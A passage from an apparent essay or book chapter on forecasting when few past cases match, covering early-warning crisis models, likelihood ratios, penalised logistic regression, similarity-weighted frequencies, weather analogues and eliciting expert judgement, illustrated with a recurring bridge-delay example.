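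Kaminsky later combined the indicators into one index, which adds up those that are signalling, each weighted by its likelihood ratio, the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio. Her forecast was how often a crisis had followed each value of the index in the past. Berg and Pattillo estimated this model for 23 countries on the months up to April 1995. An analyst working in April 1997, just before the Asian crisis, could not have used later months, because it takes 24 months to know whether a crisis followed a signal. Berg and Pattillo then tested the model on the months from May 1995 to December 1996, counting a forecast above 25% as an alarm.

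| | 1970 to April 1995 | May 1995 to December 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-crisis months with an alarm | 501 of 1,229 (41%) | 31 of 122 (25%) |
| Calm months with an alarm | 841 of 5,631 (15%) | 52 of 338 (15%) |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Overall rate of pre-crisis months | 18% | 27% |
| Alarms that came before a crisis | 37% | 37% |

The model's alarms were much less informative in the test period, even though the last row shows about the same share of correct alarms in both periods. Crises were more common in the test period, which raised that share and offset the fall in the likelihood ratio. If the ratio had stayed at 2.7, about half of the alarms would have been correct.

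The forecasts for individual countries were not very helpful either. Thailand, where the Asian crisis began, and Indonesia both had estimated risks below 17% throughout 1996. Brazil and the Philippines were consistently above 30%, and Berg and Pattillo class both as non-crisis countries. They conclude that crises are predictable, "but not very well", and that two other models they tested did no better than guesswork. A statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the alarms were uninformative, but the evidence is weaker than 460 separate cases would provide. The 460 test observations are 20 consecutive months from each of 23 countries, and one crisis can turn all of a country's months into pre-crisis months.

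When the alarm threshold was raised to a forecast of 50%, the likelihood ratio in the test period was about 14, but this was based on only six alarms, five of them correct. The model missed 117 of the 122 pre-crisis months, and a high ratio helps a forecaster only when the indicator appears.

The choice of countries may also have inflated the ratios. Edison's *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (2000) notes that such studies usually included only countries with at least one crisis. This leaves out countries that showed the warning signs for years without a crisis, so it probably removes some false alarms. Edison thinks the bias should be small in a large and varied sample. Her own version of the system gave signs of trouble in Asia months before July 1997, but it often missed crises or predicted ones that did not happen. She recommends using it as a diagnostic tool alongside ordinary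 monitoring.

An indicator can also lose its predictive value when people act on it. Berg and Pattillo point out that governments and lenders may react to a published warning sign and prevent the crisis, or that investors may watch one number so closely that a bad reading starts a panic. Publishing a ratio does not directly affect when a bridge opens, but the contractor's bank might read it and act on it.

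IMF staff have followed several such models since 1999. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reports that one long-horizon model did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on another was unclear, and two short-horizon private-sector models generally did poorly.

### Indicators that share information

With several indicators, the forecaster can multiply the starting odds by each likelihood ratio in turn. This gives an answer even when no past case had all of the indicators, as with the bridge that will stand over tidal water and has a new contractor. Of the 16 late bridges, 2 stood over tidal water (12.5%), and so did 8 of the other 24 (33%), so the ratio for tidal water is 0.375. Then

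0.67 × 6 × 0.375 = 1.5,

or a 60% chance of a late opening. If she works backwards from the shrunken rates of 62% and 26% instead, the ratios are 2.5 and 0.52, and the chance is 46%. Both are reasonable answers to a question that the table alone left open, though 60% is right at the ministry's threshold for hiring a ferry and 46% is well below it.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is correct only if the indicators are unrelated among late bridges and among on-time bridges. They can still be related in the full table, since two indicators of delay will both tend to be more common on late bridges. Multiplying gives the wrong result when one indicator makes the other more likely for reasons other than the delay.

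Suppose the analyst also has a record of which bridges got a new site manager. Every new contractor brought in its own manager, and on four other bridges the manager left.

| | More than a year late | Other bridges |
|---|---|---|
| New contractor and new manager | 4 | 1 |
| New manager only | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 10 | 21 |

A new manager has a likelihood ratio of (6/16)/(3/24), or 3. If she multiplies this by the ratio of 6 for a new contractor, the odds of a late opening become 0.67 × 3 × 6 = 12, or a 92% chance. But 80% of the same five bridges with both changes opened late. She has counted the change of contractor twice, directly and through the new manager it brought in.

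The correct calculation uses the ratio for the manager among bridges that already have a new contractor:

ratio for both = ratio for contractor × ratio for manager, given a new contractor.

All four late bridges with a new contractor had a new manager, and so did the one that was not late, so this ratio is 1 and the manager adds no information. Usually the two indicators overlap partially, and the right factor is between 1 and the second indicator's own ratio. To estimate it, the analyst has to split the contractor cell again, which leaves her only a handful of bridges to count.

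In Berg and Pattillo's currency data, which cover 23 countries, the likelihood ratio is about 2.3 for a fall in foreign reserves, 2.6 for fast growth in the ratio of broad money to reserves, and 2.2 for a high level of that ratio. All three signals partly measure how few reserves a country has. Updating the overall rate of 18% with the strongest signal alone gives 36%, while multiplying in all three likelihood ratios gives 74%. The right figure for a country with all three is probably above 36%, because the signals are not identical, but I would be surprised if it were near 74%.

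A forecaster without enough data to measure the overlap can group the indicators that have a common cause and use only the strongest from each group. This loses some information but avoids the worst overconfidence. Kaminsky instead adds up the weights, which would double-count reserves if she read the total as odds. She then checks how often each total came before a crisis, so the whole index becomes a single indicator with its own observed frequency. This works with thousands of country-months but would be hard with 38 trends.

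### Logistic regression and its penalties

Logistic regression estimates the effects of several indicators together, so it can allow for their overlap. With two yes/no indicators the model is

ln(odds) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂,

where each x is 1 if the case has the indicator and 0 if it doesn't. The number a gives the odds for a case with neither. Each b is the logarithm of an odds ratio, with the other indicator held fixed.

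In the table of contractors and managers, a new contractor by itself has an odds ratio of 7.7 and a new manager 4.2. Fitting both in one regression removes the double counting, and the odds ratios fall to 4 and 2.1. Bridges with neither change have odds of 10/21, and 10/21 × 4 × 2.1 = 4, which is again 80%. Regression also helped with the currency data. In related work, Berg and Pattillo replaced the signals with a probit regression, a close relative of logistic regression, and generally got better forecasts. They also found little support for the idea that crossing a particular threshold matters.

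The usual way to fit the model is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the coefficients that make the observed outcomes as probable as possible. This fails when a cell has no events. If the coefficient for performance proxies implies a 10% chance of a large jump, the probability of seeing none in six trends is 53%. At 1% the probability is 94%, and at 0.1% it is 99.4%. The fit keeps improving as the coefficient falls, so no finite value is best. Software then stops at a large negative number with a very large standard error, and forecasts practically 0% for the next performance proxy. An indicator that perfectly split all 38 trends into those that jumped and those that didn't would cause the same failure in both directions, with forecasts of 0% and 100%. Statisticians call this problem separation. It happens most often in small tables, where a perfect split can easily occur by chance.

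A penalty on extreme coefficients prevents this. In 1993 the statistician David Firth proposed adding half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood. The information matrix measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients, and its determinant shrinks as the fitted chances approach 0 or 100%. Firth wanted to reduce the bias of maximum likelihood in small samples, but his penalty also keeps the estimates finite. With a single yes/no indicator, it has the same effect as adding half a case to each of the four counts, so the estimate for performance proxies is 0.5/7, or 7%.

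In 2008, Gelman and three co-authors suggested a different default, which gives each coefficient a Cauchy distribution centred on zero with a scale of 2.5. This implies a 50% prior chance that the odds ratio is between 1/12 and 12. Small effects are most likely, but the distribution has long tails, so strong data can still produce a large coefficient. For the performance proxies, the most probable coefficient again implies a rate of about 7%. If the forecaster expects smaller effects and sets the scale to 1, the rate is 16%. The default is meant to suit many kinds of data, and a forecaster who knows something about her own should not treat it as neutral.

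Ordinary logistic regression tends to underestimate the chances of rare events such as wars. In 2001, the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng recommended a correction for this bias. They also showed that researchers can save work by collecting data on all of the wars but only a fraction of the peaceful cases, and then correcting the intercept a for the sampling. The indicators' coefficients don't need this sampling correction, for the same reason that a case-control study can leave likelihood ratios unchanged.

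Their correction divides the fitted odds by

[(1 − t)/t] × [s/(1 − s)],

where t is the true overall rate and s is the rate in the sample. With Sempere's 8% for t and 15/38 for s, the divisor is 11.5 × 15/23, or 7.5. The odds for product features in the AI Impacts table are 11/5, or 2.2, and 2.2/7.5 is 0.29, a chance of 23%. This matches the earlier result from the likelihood ratio, but the regression version also works with several overlapping indicators. It depends on the same assumption about how cases entered the sample.

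### Ten events per variable

Medical researchers have long used a rule of thumb that a regression should have at least ten events per variable. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* defines this figure as the number of events or non-events, whichever is smaller, divided by the number of coefficients. The technology table has 15 trends with large jumps, so by this rule it can support one yes/no indicator. Using all four metric types takes three coefficients, which leaves five events for each. The 16 late bridges are too few to include both the contractor and tidal water.

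Researchers sometimes break the rule unintentionally. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss* reports a study planned for ten patients per variable instead of ten events. Only 18 of the 115 patients had lost enough muscle to count as events, which left about three events for each of six variables. The study therefore presents its logistic model as exploratory.

The rule of ten events per variable has weak support. Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, point out that only one of three earlier simulation studies supported it. They compared maximum likelihood with Firth's correction in their own simulations and found that estimation problems also depend on factors other than events per variable, including total sample size.

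The bridge and trend examples show why events per variable cannot be enough on its own. A regression with only the performance-proxy indicator has 15 events per variable, well above the rule's minimum of ten, yet maximum likelihood gives an infinite coefficient. A regression with only the new contractor has 16, and its estimate depends on one bridge that was finished on time. The rule counts events in the whole table, but the forecaster's problem is that few cases share the indicator. She should check the smallest of the four counts before events per variable.

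Too few events usually make forecasts too extreme. Collins and Riley, in *Penalisation and shrinkage methods do not guarantee a reliable prediction model*, describe how standard regressions put new people's predicted probabilities too far from the average, especially with many variables and a small sample. Penalties counter this. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* includes simulations modelled on 128 patients with penile cancer, 25 events and nine variables. The predicted probabilities from all the shrinkage methods matched the outcomes better than those from maximum likelihood. Dropping the weaker variables one at a time, which many researchers do instead, did about as badly as maximum likelihood.

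However, many methods estimate the strength of the penalty from the same small sample. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, examined how uncertainty in these estimates harms the forecasts and found the methods least reliable in small samples, where forecasters most need them. The prior strength estimated from the technology table was also unreliable, since one more jump among the performance proxies would have nearly doubled it.

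These findings are compatible because a penalty can improve forecasts on average across many samples and still be badly wrong in the one sample a forecaster has. With 15 events, I would have her set the penalty beforehand from the size of effect she expects, as with the Cauchy scale, rather than estimate it from the data. She can then try a weaker and a stronger penalty and report how far the forecast moves. She should also fix the list of indicators in advance. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* reviews work in which researchers repeatedly resampled their data, and warns that the choice of variables is highly unstable in small samples.

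Even with a well-chosen penalty, the analyst cannot tell whether a new contractor does more harm over tidal water than elsewhere. The regression applies the same odds multiplier for a new contractor to every bridge. To let the multiplier differ over tidal water, she would need an extra coefficient for bridges with both features, and none of the 40 had both. A penalty centred on zero would set that coefficient to zero, whatever its true value.

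## Weighting past cases by similarity

Although none of the 40 bridges had both a new contractor and a tidal site, 15 had one or the other. The analyst can keep all 40 in the calculation and give more weight to those that resemble hers. If bridge i has weight wᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 when it opened more than a year late and 0 when it did not, her estimate is

Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

which is the weight of the late bridges divided by the weight of all of them. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, point out that the two familiar rates are the extremes of this formula. Equal weights give the overall rate. A weight of 1 for exact matches and 0 for everything else gives the cell's own rate.

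Suppose the analyst can find the length and water depth of only eight of her bridges. The new bridge will be 600 metres long, over 10 metres of water. She halves a past bridge's weight for every 200 metres of difference in length, and halves it again for every 5 metres of difference in depth.

| Bridge | Length | Depth | Weight | More than a year late? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 m | 15 m | 0.5 | yes |
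| B | 400 m | 10 m | 0.5 | yes |
| C | 800 m | 5 m | 0.25 | no |
| D | 400 m | 5 m | 0.25 | yes |
| E | 200 m | 10 m | 0.25 | no |
| F | 200 m | 5 m | 0.125 | no |
| G | 1,000 m | 15 m | 0.125 | yes |
| H | 200 m | 0 m | 0.0625 | no |

No bridge matches on both facts, so exact matching would leave her with no cases to count. The late bridges have a total weight of 1.375 out of 2.0625, which gives an estimate of 67%. Without weights, the estimate would be 50%. If she divided the weight by four at each step instead of by two, it would be 80%.

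### How many cases the weights leave

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, because a few cases then decide most of it. With independent outcomes, the weighted average has variance p(1 − p) × Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)², compared with p(1 − p)/n for an ordinary average of n cases. The two are equal when n is

effective number of cases = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size for the eight bridges is 2.0625²/0.723, or 5.9. With the steeper weights it falls to 3.8. It would be 8 if the weights were equal, and close to 1 if one bridge had nearly all the weight.

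The effective number measures noise and ignores relevance. If all eight bridges had bridge H's weight of 0.0625, the effective number would be 8, even though none of them would be much like the new bridge. An analyst who also wants to shrink the estimate should therefore use the total weight, on a scale where an exact match counts as 1. Adding four imaginary bridges at the overall rate of 40% gives (1.375 + 1.6)/(2.06 + 4), or 49%. Treating the eight bridges as 5.9 full matches would give 56%, which relies too heavily on these bridges because none of them is a full match.

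The formula does not correct for overlap, so if one storm delayed both A and B, the analyst has to allow for that separately.

### Matching the weather

Meteorologists ran into the shortage of matching cases early, despite having far more data than most forecasters. In 1969 Edward Lorenz searched five years of twice-daily records for pairs of moments when the atmosphere was in nearly the same state. He compared maps of three pressure levels over the whole northern hemisphere and found no good match among about 3,650 sets. In 1994 Huug van den Dool estimated that it would take about 10^30 years of records, or 10^20 times the age of the universe, to find two flow patterns that agreed over such an area to within measurement error.

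The numbers get this large for the same reason that cells end up empty. If two days match closely on one independent quantity a tenth of the time, they match on thirty such quantities only one time in 10^30. Van den Dool concluded that 10 to 100 years of data were enough only for small areas, or for matches on two or three broad features of the map. Even then, some weather states recur much less often than others, so the average wait for a match can be a poor estimate of the wait for a match to today's weather.

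He also proposed building an analogue out of several imperfect ones. Suppose today is 3 degrees warmer than normal in one city and 1 degree warmer in another. One past day was 2 degrees warmer than normal in the first city and normal in the second, and another was 1 degree warmer in both. Neither day matches today, but their departures from normal add up to today's. If the first was followed by a day 1 degree above normal and the second by a day half a degree above, the constructed forecast is 1.5 degrees above normal. This works as long as the effects roughly add up, which is often a reasonable assumption for small departures from normal weather. The method works poorly for yes/no events because the weights need not add up to one and some may be negative, so the "probability" of a late bridge could come out at 130%.

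The analog ensemble is another way to avoid matching the whole atmosphere. Delle Monache, Eckel and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic weather prediction with an analog ensemble*, start from the current forecast of a physics-based weather model. For one place and one lead time (say, 24 hours ahead), they look for past forecasts by the same model with similar values of a few selected features. They then collect the weather that stations observed after each one. For instance, if the wind exceeded some limit after 6 of the 20 closest past forecasts, the chance that it will this time is about 30%.

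They tested the method on wind speed and temperature forecasts up to 48 hours ahead at 550 stations in the contiguous United States, from 23 April to 31 July 2011. The archive of past forecasts covered only 12 to 15 months. The analog ensemble matched or beat both logistic regression applied to the same model and statistically corrected forecasts from a 21-member ensemble, which required more computation. A hundred days in spring and summer is a short test, and a rare storm might have no close analogue in 15 months. Still, the method achieved these results with an archive far shorter than van den Dool's 10^30 years.

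The weather method has to match only a few numbers because the weather model has already condensed the state of the atmosphere into a forecast. A conference abstract, *Optimization of the Analog Ensemble Method* (2013), reports initial results suggesting that the method works best when the matching is fully local. The bridge analyst could also match on forecasts if engineers had recorded an expected delay for each of her 40 bridges. She would look for bridges with a similar expected delay and count how many opened late. This would replace four indicators (contractor, tides, length and depth) with one, but its usefulness would depend on how accurate the engineers' forecasts were.

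Seasonal forecasters have a harder time, because each year adds only one winter to their records. Suppose a record contains 24 El Niño winters, when the tropical Pacific is unusually warm. The forecaster also wants to match the current direction of the winds high above the equator, which reverse roughly every 14 months. If half of the winters match, 12 are left, and if a quarter of those had a strong El Niño like the present one, only 3 are left.

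She could give those three winters a weight of 1 and multiply a winter's weight by 0.2 for each fact that differs. Three strong winters with the other wind direction and nine weaker ones with the right direction then count 0.2 each, and the remaining nine count 0.04 each. The effective number of cases is 9.5, or 19 if she multiplies by 0.5 instead. The weighting adds no new information about strong El Niños. It reduces noise but adds some bias from less similar winters, and whether that improves the forecast depends on how much the two facts matter.

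### Smoothing across categories

Distance is easy to define for lengths and depths, but metric types have no natural distance between them. Aitchison and Aitken (1976), in *Multivariate Binary Discrimination by Kernel Method*, extended kernel smoothing, a weighting technique, from continuous measurements to yes/no facts and categories. One of their data sets was for diagnosing an eye disease from ten yes/no symptoms. Those symptoms can combine in 1,024 ways, far too many for most sets of medical records to cover.

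Hsiao, Li and Racine (2007) use a simple version in *A consistent model specification test with mixed discrete and continuous data*. A past case gets a weight of 1 if its category matches the new case's, and a weight of λ, between 0 and 1, if it doesn't. Only cases in the matching cell count when λ = 0 (full splitting), and all cases count equally when λ = 1 (full pooling). With several indicators, each has its own λ, and the forecaster multiplies the weights. For ordered categories such as good, fair and poor, the weight is λ for one step of difference and λ² for two. The analyst's rule of halving a bridge's weight at each step sets λ = ½.

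For a single indicator, this is shrinkage in another form. Suppose the event happened in k of the n cases in the cell and in K of all N cases, so the overall rate p is K/N. The smoothed rate is

(k + λ(K − k)) / (n + λ(N − n)) = ((1 − λ)k + λK) / ((1 − λ)n + λN).

Dividing the top and bottom by 1 − λ gives

(k + m·p) / (n + m), with m = λN / (1 − λ).

This is the shrinkage formula with prior strength m. Kiefer and Racine (2016), in *The Smooth Colonel and the Reverend Find Common Ground*, derive the more general result for regressions, in which the smoothed estimate for each group is closely related to the posterior mean from a hierarchical Bayesian model. They advise a larger λ when the groups seem alike and a smaller one when they seem different.

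The formula for m also shows that the same λ gives a stronger prior as the number of trends grows. If a forecaster counts each trend of another type as a tenth of a performance proxy, the prior strength with 38 trends is 4.2. If she then found 342 more trends of other types and kept the same λ, the prior strength would rise to 42, and the six performance proxies would hardly affect their own estimate. Kiefer and Racine accordingly recommend less smoothing in larger samples.

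Forecasters usually choose λ by cross-validation. For each candidate value, they forecast each trend from the other 37 and add up the squared errors. They then pick the value with the smallest total. The totals for AI Impacts' four groups of metric types are as follows.

| λ | Equivalent prior strength m | Total squared error | Estimate for performance proxies (0 of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full splitting) | 0 | 7.50 | 0% |
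| 0.04 | 1.6 | 7.43 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 7.53 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 9.5 | 7.82 | 24% |
| 1 (full pooling) | unlimited | 9.58 | 39% |

The best value of λ is about 0.04, which implies the same prior strength as the moment estimate, 1.6, and the same 8% for performance proxies. The two methods agree because they both depend on the same differences among the four groups, so their agreement is not independent support for 8%. The totals are clear evidence against full pooling, but they differ by little more than 1% between λ = 0 and λ = 0.1, while the forecast rises from 0% to 16%.

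With enough data, cross-validation can also detect useless indicators. Ouyang, Li and Racine (2009), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Regression Functions with Discrete Regressors*, prove that as the sample grows, an irrelevant indicator's λ has a high probability of approaching 1, which removes the indicator from the forecast. Hsiao and colleagues report that smoothing often predicted new cases substantially better than splitting on real data, including data on patents, crop yields and medical treatment. Their favourable review is of a method they developed, but the result makes sense because smoothing adds some bias and removes more variance.

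Smoothing works less well on small tables. Aitchison and Aitken chose λ by maximum likelihood, and Hall (1981) showed in *On Nonparametric Multivariate Binary Discrimination* that their choice can behave erratically when some cells are empty or nearly empty. He proposed minimizing a measure of the overall squared error instead. Smoothing can also make estimates worse when the data mix categories with continuous measurements. Zelenyuk's *Generalized nonparametric smoothing with mixed discrete and continuous data* found many cases in numerical experiments where fully separate estimates for each category had lower bias and lower variance. This happened because the smoothed estimates used the same smoothing of the continuous measurement in every category. The problem could affect a forecaster who combines bridge length with a change of contractor, but not one who uses only metric types.

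### The axioms behind the formula

A similarity-weighted frequency follows from two axioms about how evidence should combine. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, consider a forecaster who assigns probabilities to the outcomes of one new case given any possible database of past cases. The first axiom, invariance, requires that the order of the past cases not affect those probabilities. A forecaster who thinks recent bridges are more relevant can still satisfy it by recording the year as one of the facts about each bridge.

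The second axiom, concatenation, concerns combining two databases. If the analyst estimates a 30% chance of a late opening from one ministry's records and 50% from another's, her estimate from the combined records must fall between the two. Similarly, someone who gets the same advice from two doctors with different patients usually feels reassured, and does not expect the opposite advice once the doctors pool their files.

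Billot and colleagues prove that anyone who satisfies both axioms must be averaging the probabilities suggested by each single case, with a fixed positive weight for each kind of case. The weights are unique, apart from a common multiplier. If we also assume that an outcome that never occurred in the database gets a probability of zero, and that renaming the outcomes makes no difference, the average becomes the weighted frequency of outcomes.

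The theorem requires that the probabilities from different databases do not all lie on one line. With only two possible outcomes they always do, so there must be at least three, such as on time, slightly late and very late. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler derived the yes/no version from separate axioms. In a comment on the 2005 result, Wang (2019) extended the proof to databases in which several cases suggest the same probabilities. Forecasters need that extension because every bridge that opened very late suggests the same 100% chance of opening very late.

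The concatenation axiom is hard to accept for small tables, however. Suppose a forecaster uses a prior strength of 4 and an overall rate of 39%. If she has six performance proxies without a jump, her forecast is 16%. Another six from a different archive would also give 16% on their own. By the axiom, the twelve together must give 16%, but the shrinkage formula gives 10%. The lower figure is surely right, since twelve trends without a jump are stronger evidence than six. Under the axioms, duplicating every case in a database never changes the forecast, so the amount of evidence has no effect.

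Billot and colleagues recognise the most extreme form of the problem, where there is only one past case and the formula gives its outcome a probability of 100%, however little it resembles the new case. They intend the formula for large databases that still lack cases for some combinations of facts. Eight bridges are too few, so the imaginary cases are still necessary.

Weighted frequencies also cannot extend a trend beyond the range of past cases. Gilboa and colleagues give an example in which an event happened in 10% of past cases when some measure stood at 1, 20% when it stood at 2, 30% at 3 and 40% at 4. If the measure now stands at 5, 50% is a sensible forecast, but no set of positive weights on the past cases can give more than 40%. A regression can extrapolate, though the trend may not continue. The formula also works poorly when cases affect one another. The lessons that governments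 draw from one war change the chance of the next, so earlier wars help cause the outcome as well as provide evidence about it.

### When the distance is a guess

The most serious objection to weighting is that it replaces one arbitrary choice, the reference class, with another, the measure of distance. LSCE DataVis Group, which runs an online tool for finding weather analogues, warns users that the choice of criterion strongly affects which past days count as closest, and that there is no objective reason to prefer one.

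Gilboa and colleagues think the data can be used to decide how much each fact should count. They give each fact its own importance in the distance and let a case's weight fall exponentially as the distance grows. Then they choose the importances that best predict each past case from the others, much as cross-validation chooses λ. They admit that learning the weights from the data breaks the concatenation axiom, which was the justification for using weights. To repair this, they suggest updating the weights only at intervals and treating them as fixed in between, which they call "rather awkward".

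A more practical difficulty with 40 bridges is that the forecast depends heavily on which indicator the analyst thinks matters more. Suppose she thinks it is the change of contractor rather than the tidal site. She multiplies a past bridge's weight by 0.1 if its contractor did not change and by 0.5 if it did not stand over tidal water. The 5 bridges with a new contractor then count 0.5 each, the 10 tidal bridges 0.1, and the other 25 bridges 0.05. The forecast is 2.7/4.75, or 57%. If she thinks the tidal site matters more and swaps the two multipliers, the forecast is 1.9/6.75, or 28%.

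The table gives her little basis for choosing between the two sets of weights. When she forecasts each of the 40 bridges from the other 39, the total squared error is 9.5 with the first set, 9.8 with the second, and 10.1 if she ignores both facts. The first set does slightly better than the second, but a few bridges could reverse that, and none of the 40 has the combination she is trying to forecast.

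Treating the two facts as equally important is also a guess, even though it looks neutral. It gives exactly 40% for any shared λ above zero, because 6 of the 15 partly matching bridges opened late, the same share as among the other 25. The tidal bridges pull the estimate down strongly because there are twice as many of them as bridges with a new contractor. But how often ministries build over tidal water has nothing to do with whether the tides or a bankruptcy cause more delay.

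The analyst should fix her weights in advance, then repeat the forecast with at least one other set she could have defended. Here the forecasts would range from 28% to 57%, all below the 60% at which the ministry should hire the ferry. To narrow the range, she needs to know how a bankruptcy would delay work in tidal water, and she is more likely to learn that from engineers than by reweighting the same 40 bridges.

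## Using judgement for the missing numbers

Engineers who have built in tidal water know things about delay that aren't in the analyst's table. If she only asks them how likely the bridge is to open late, she gets one number and can't tell what went into it. It is better for her to ask for the numbers she can't get from the table and do the calculation herself.

| Missing number | What to ask the engineer |
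|---|---|
| Analogues | "Which bridges have you known where the contractor changed, or where tides limited the work? List as many as you can before judging how similar they are." |
| Similarity | "How many bridges like this one would teach you as much as one tidal bridge that lost its contractor?" |
| Prior strength | "You expect 40% of such bridges to open late. You hear about one, and it opened late. What do you now expect for the next?" |
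| Likelihood ratio | "Of 100 tidal bridges that opened more than a year late, how many would have changed contractor? And of 100 that did not open late?" |

If the engineer's answer to the similarity question is four, each of those bridges gets a weight of a quarter.

The analyst can calculate the prior strength, m, from how much one late bridge would change the engineer's estimate. If it would move him from p to x, the shrinkage formula gives m = (1 − x)/(x − p). Moving from 40% to 50% means m = 5, which puts the estimate for the five bridges with a new contractor exactly at the ministry's 60% threshold. Had he said 45%, m would be 11 and the estimate 53%. Had he said 55%, m would be 3 and the estimate 65%. Few people can reliably tell whether their own estimate is 45% or 55%, so the analyst should check the answer with another question, such as what the engineer would expect after ten such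 bridges, all of them late. He should say 80% if m = 5 and 69% if m = 11.

Sometimes the starting rate is missing too. Laplace's rule would have given the first American president a 50% chance of resigning, which *Base Rates and Reference Classes* considers too high. The chapter suggests guessing how likely George Washington was to resign, or taking a rate from a wider class.

Suppose the engineer answers 20 and 5, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. This ratio already applies to tidal bridges, so the analyst doesn't have to assume that the two facts are unrelated. Her shrunken rate for tidal bridges was 26%, and multiplying the odds by 4 raises it to 58%. The ratio would have to be about 4.3 to justify the ferry, so it's worth asking the engineer how sure he is that the ratio isn't 5.

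The question "Of ten bridges, how many?" is easier to picture but too coarse for a rare sign. Five in a hundred must be rounded to none or one in ten, which makes the ratio either infinite or 2.

She can also check his answers against her table. If 26% of tidal bridges open late, answers of 20 and 5 imply that about 9% of all tidal bridges change contractor. None of her ten tidal bridges did, which would happen 39% of the time at that rate. Answers of 80 and 20 give the same ratio of 4, but they imply that 36% change contractor. The chance of none in ten would then be about 1%, so an engineer who gave those answers may have misunderstood the question.

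### Structured analogies

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004), the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested a formal way of collecting analogies from experts. An administrator writes a short description of the case and recruits people, preferably at least five, who are likely to know similar cases. Each expert lists as many analogies as possible, rates their similarity to the new case from 0 to 10, and matches each analogy's outcome to a possible outcome of the new case. The administrator then uses a fixed rule to turn these answers into a forecast. In Green and Armstrong's test, the forecast was the outcome of the analogy with the highest rating.

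One expert read a disguised account of a hostile bid for a telephone company and offered three analogies: a bank takeover (rated 8 for similarity), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover had the highest rating, and its outcome matched the option in which the bid succeeds at about the offered price, so that option became the forecast.

The test used eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, an artists' sit-in and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Experts chose among three to six possible outcomes for each.

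| Forecasts | Number | Correct, averaged over the conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | | 28% |
| Experts using unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| Expert gave two or more analogies | 44 | 56% |
| The same, with direct experience of the closest one | 23 | 60% |

The published version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), reports the same 32%, 46% and 60%. In a companion study described in INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007), undergraduates got 29% right, so the experts gained very little from their knowledge until they were given a procedure.

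Structured analogies did better on seven of the eight conflicts, but eight is a small sample. Without the dam dispute, where accuracy rose from 50% to 92%, the gain shrinks from 14 percentage points to 10. Green and Armstrong report a one-sided p-value of 0.04, and a two-sided version of the same test gives about 0.09. They did not assign experts to the methods at random. Fewer people completed the longer questionnaire, and those who did may have been keener or better informed.

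The rule bases the forecast mostly on the closest analogy. Experts with more than one analogy may therefore have done better than those with only one (56% against 38%) mainly because people who can think of several know the subject better. But experts with at least five years' experience in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest.

When Green and Armstrong tried four ways of using all 210 analogies, accuracy fell to 39 or 40%. This is some evidence against giving much weight to distant analogues. But a case rated 8 on their scale is not necessarily worth twice as much as one rated 4, so any weighting built on the scale is rough. Asking engineers how many bridges equal one exact match avoids that problem, though nobody has shown that they can answer it well.

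The experts also made their own forecasts after listing analogies, and were right 42% of the time. In 22 cases their forecasts contradicted their own analogies. They were right in 25% of these, while the rule would have been right in 45%. The sample is small, but it favours leaving the final calculation to the analyst.

Evidence from sales is less encouraging. Green and Armstrong cite a 1993 study by McIntyre, Achabal and Miller, who used a related method to forecast sales during promotions. The method did no better than an expert buyer on the two products they tested. Analogies may work better for predicting one's own work. Green and Armstrong also cite a 1994 experiment by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, in which 123 people estimated when they would finish a computer assignment. Those who recalled similar tasks were less optimistic and were twice as likely to finish by the date they had given.

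None of these tests shows how to get a good probability. Green and Armstrong's method picks one outcome and scores it as right or wrong, but the ministry needs to know whether the chance is 50% or 70%.

### When a vivid sign crowds out the overall rate

An expert who estimates a probability directly may pay too much attention to whatever is unusual about the case. The standard demonstration is a puzzle from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Bar-Hillel (1977) used as the starting point for her experiments in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*. In a city, 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab hits someone at night and drives off, and a witness says it was Green. In tests, the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. What is the chance that the cab was Green?

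Out of 100 cabs, 15 are Green, and the witness would call 12 of them Green. The witness would also call 17 of the 85 Blue cabs Green. So 12 of the 29 cabs called Green are Green, or 41%. Among 147 people in three studies, the median answer was 80%, which is the witness's accuracy. In Bar-Hillel's own run, only about a tenth of the answers were roughly right.

She then set the same arithmetic in a different story. One of two motors in a pumping station has caused 85% of past breakdowns and the other 15%. After a new breakdown, a device that is right 80% of the time indicates that the more reliable motor is at fault. The correct probability that this motor failed is again 41%, and the median answer was now 40%. People used the overall rate when it gave them information about the motors themselves. The effect varied, though, with median answers ranging from 38% to 75% across seven stories designed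 to make the two facts seem equally relevant.

Bar-Hillel's explanation is that people rank facts by how relevant they seem, and judge by the most relevant one alone unless another seems equally relevant. They rank facts about the particular case, and facts that look like causes, highest. A contractor's bankruptcy is both, while "26% of tidal bridges open late" sounds like just a statistic. If tidal bridges tend to open on time because planners leave extra months for bad weather, the analyst should give the engineer that reason, which makes him more likely to take the rate into account.

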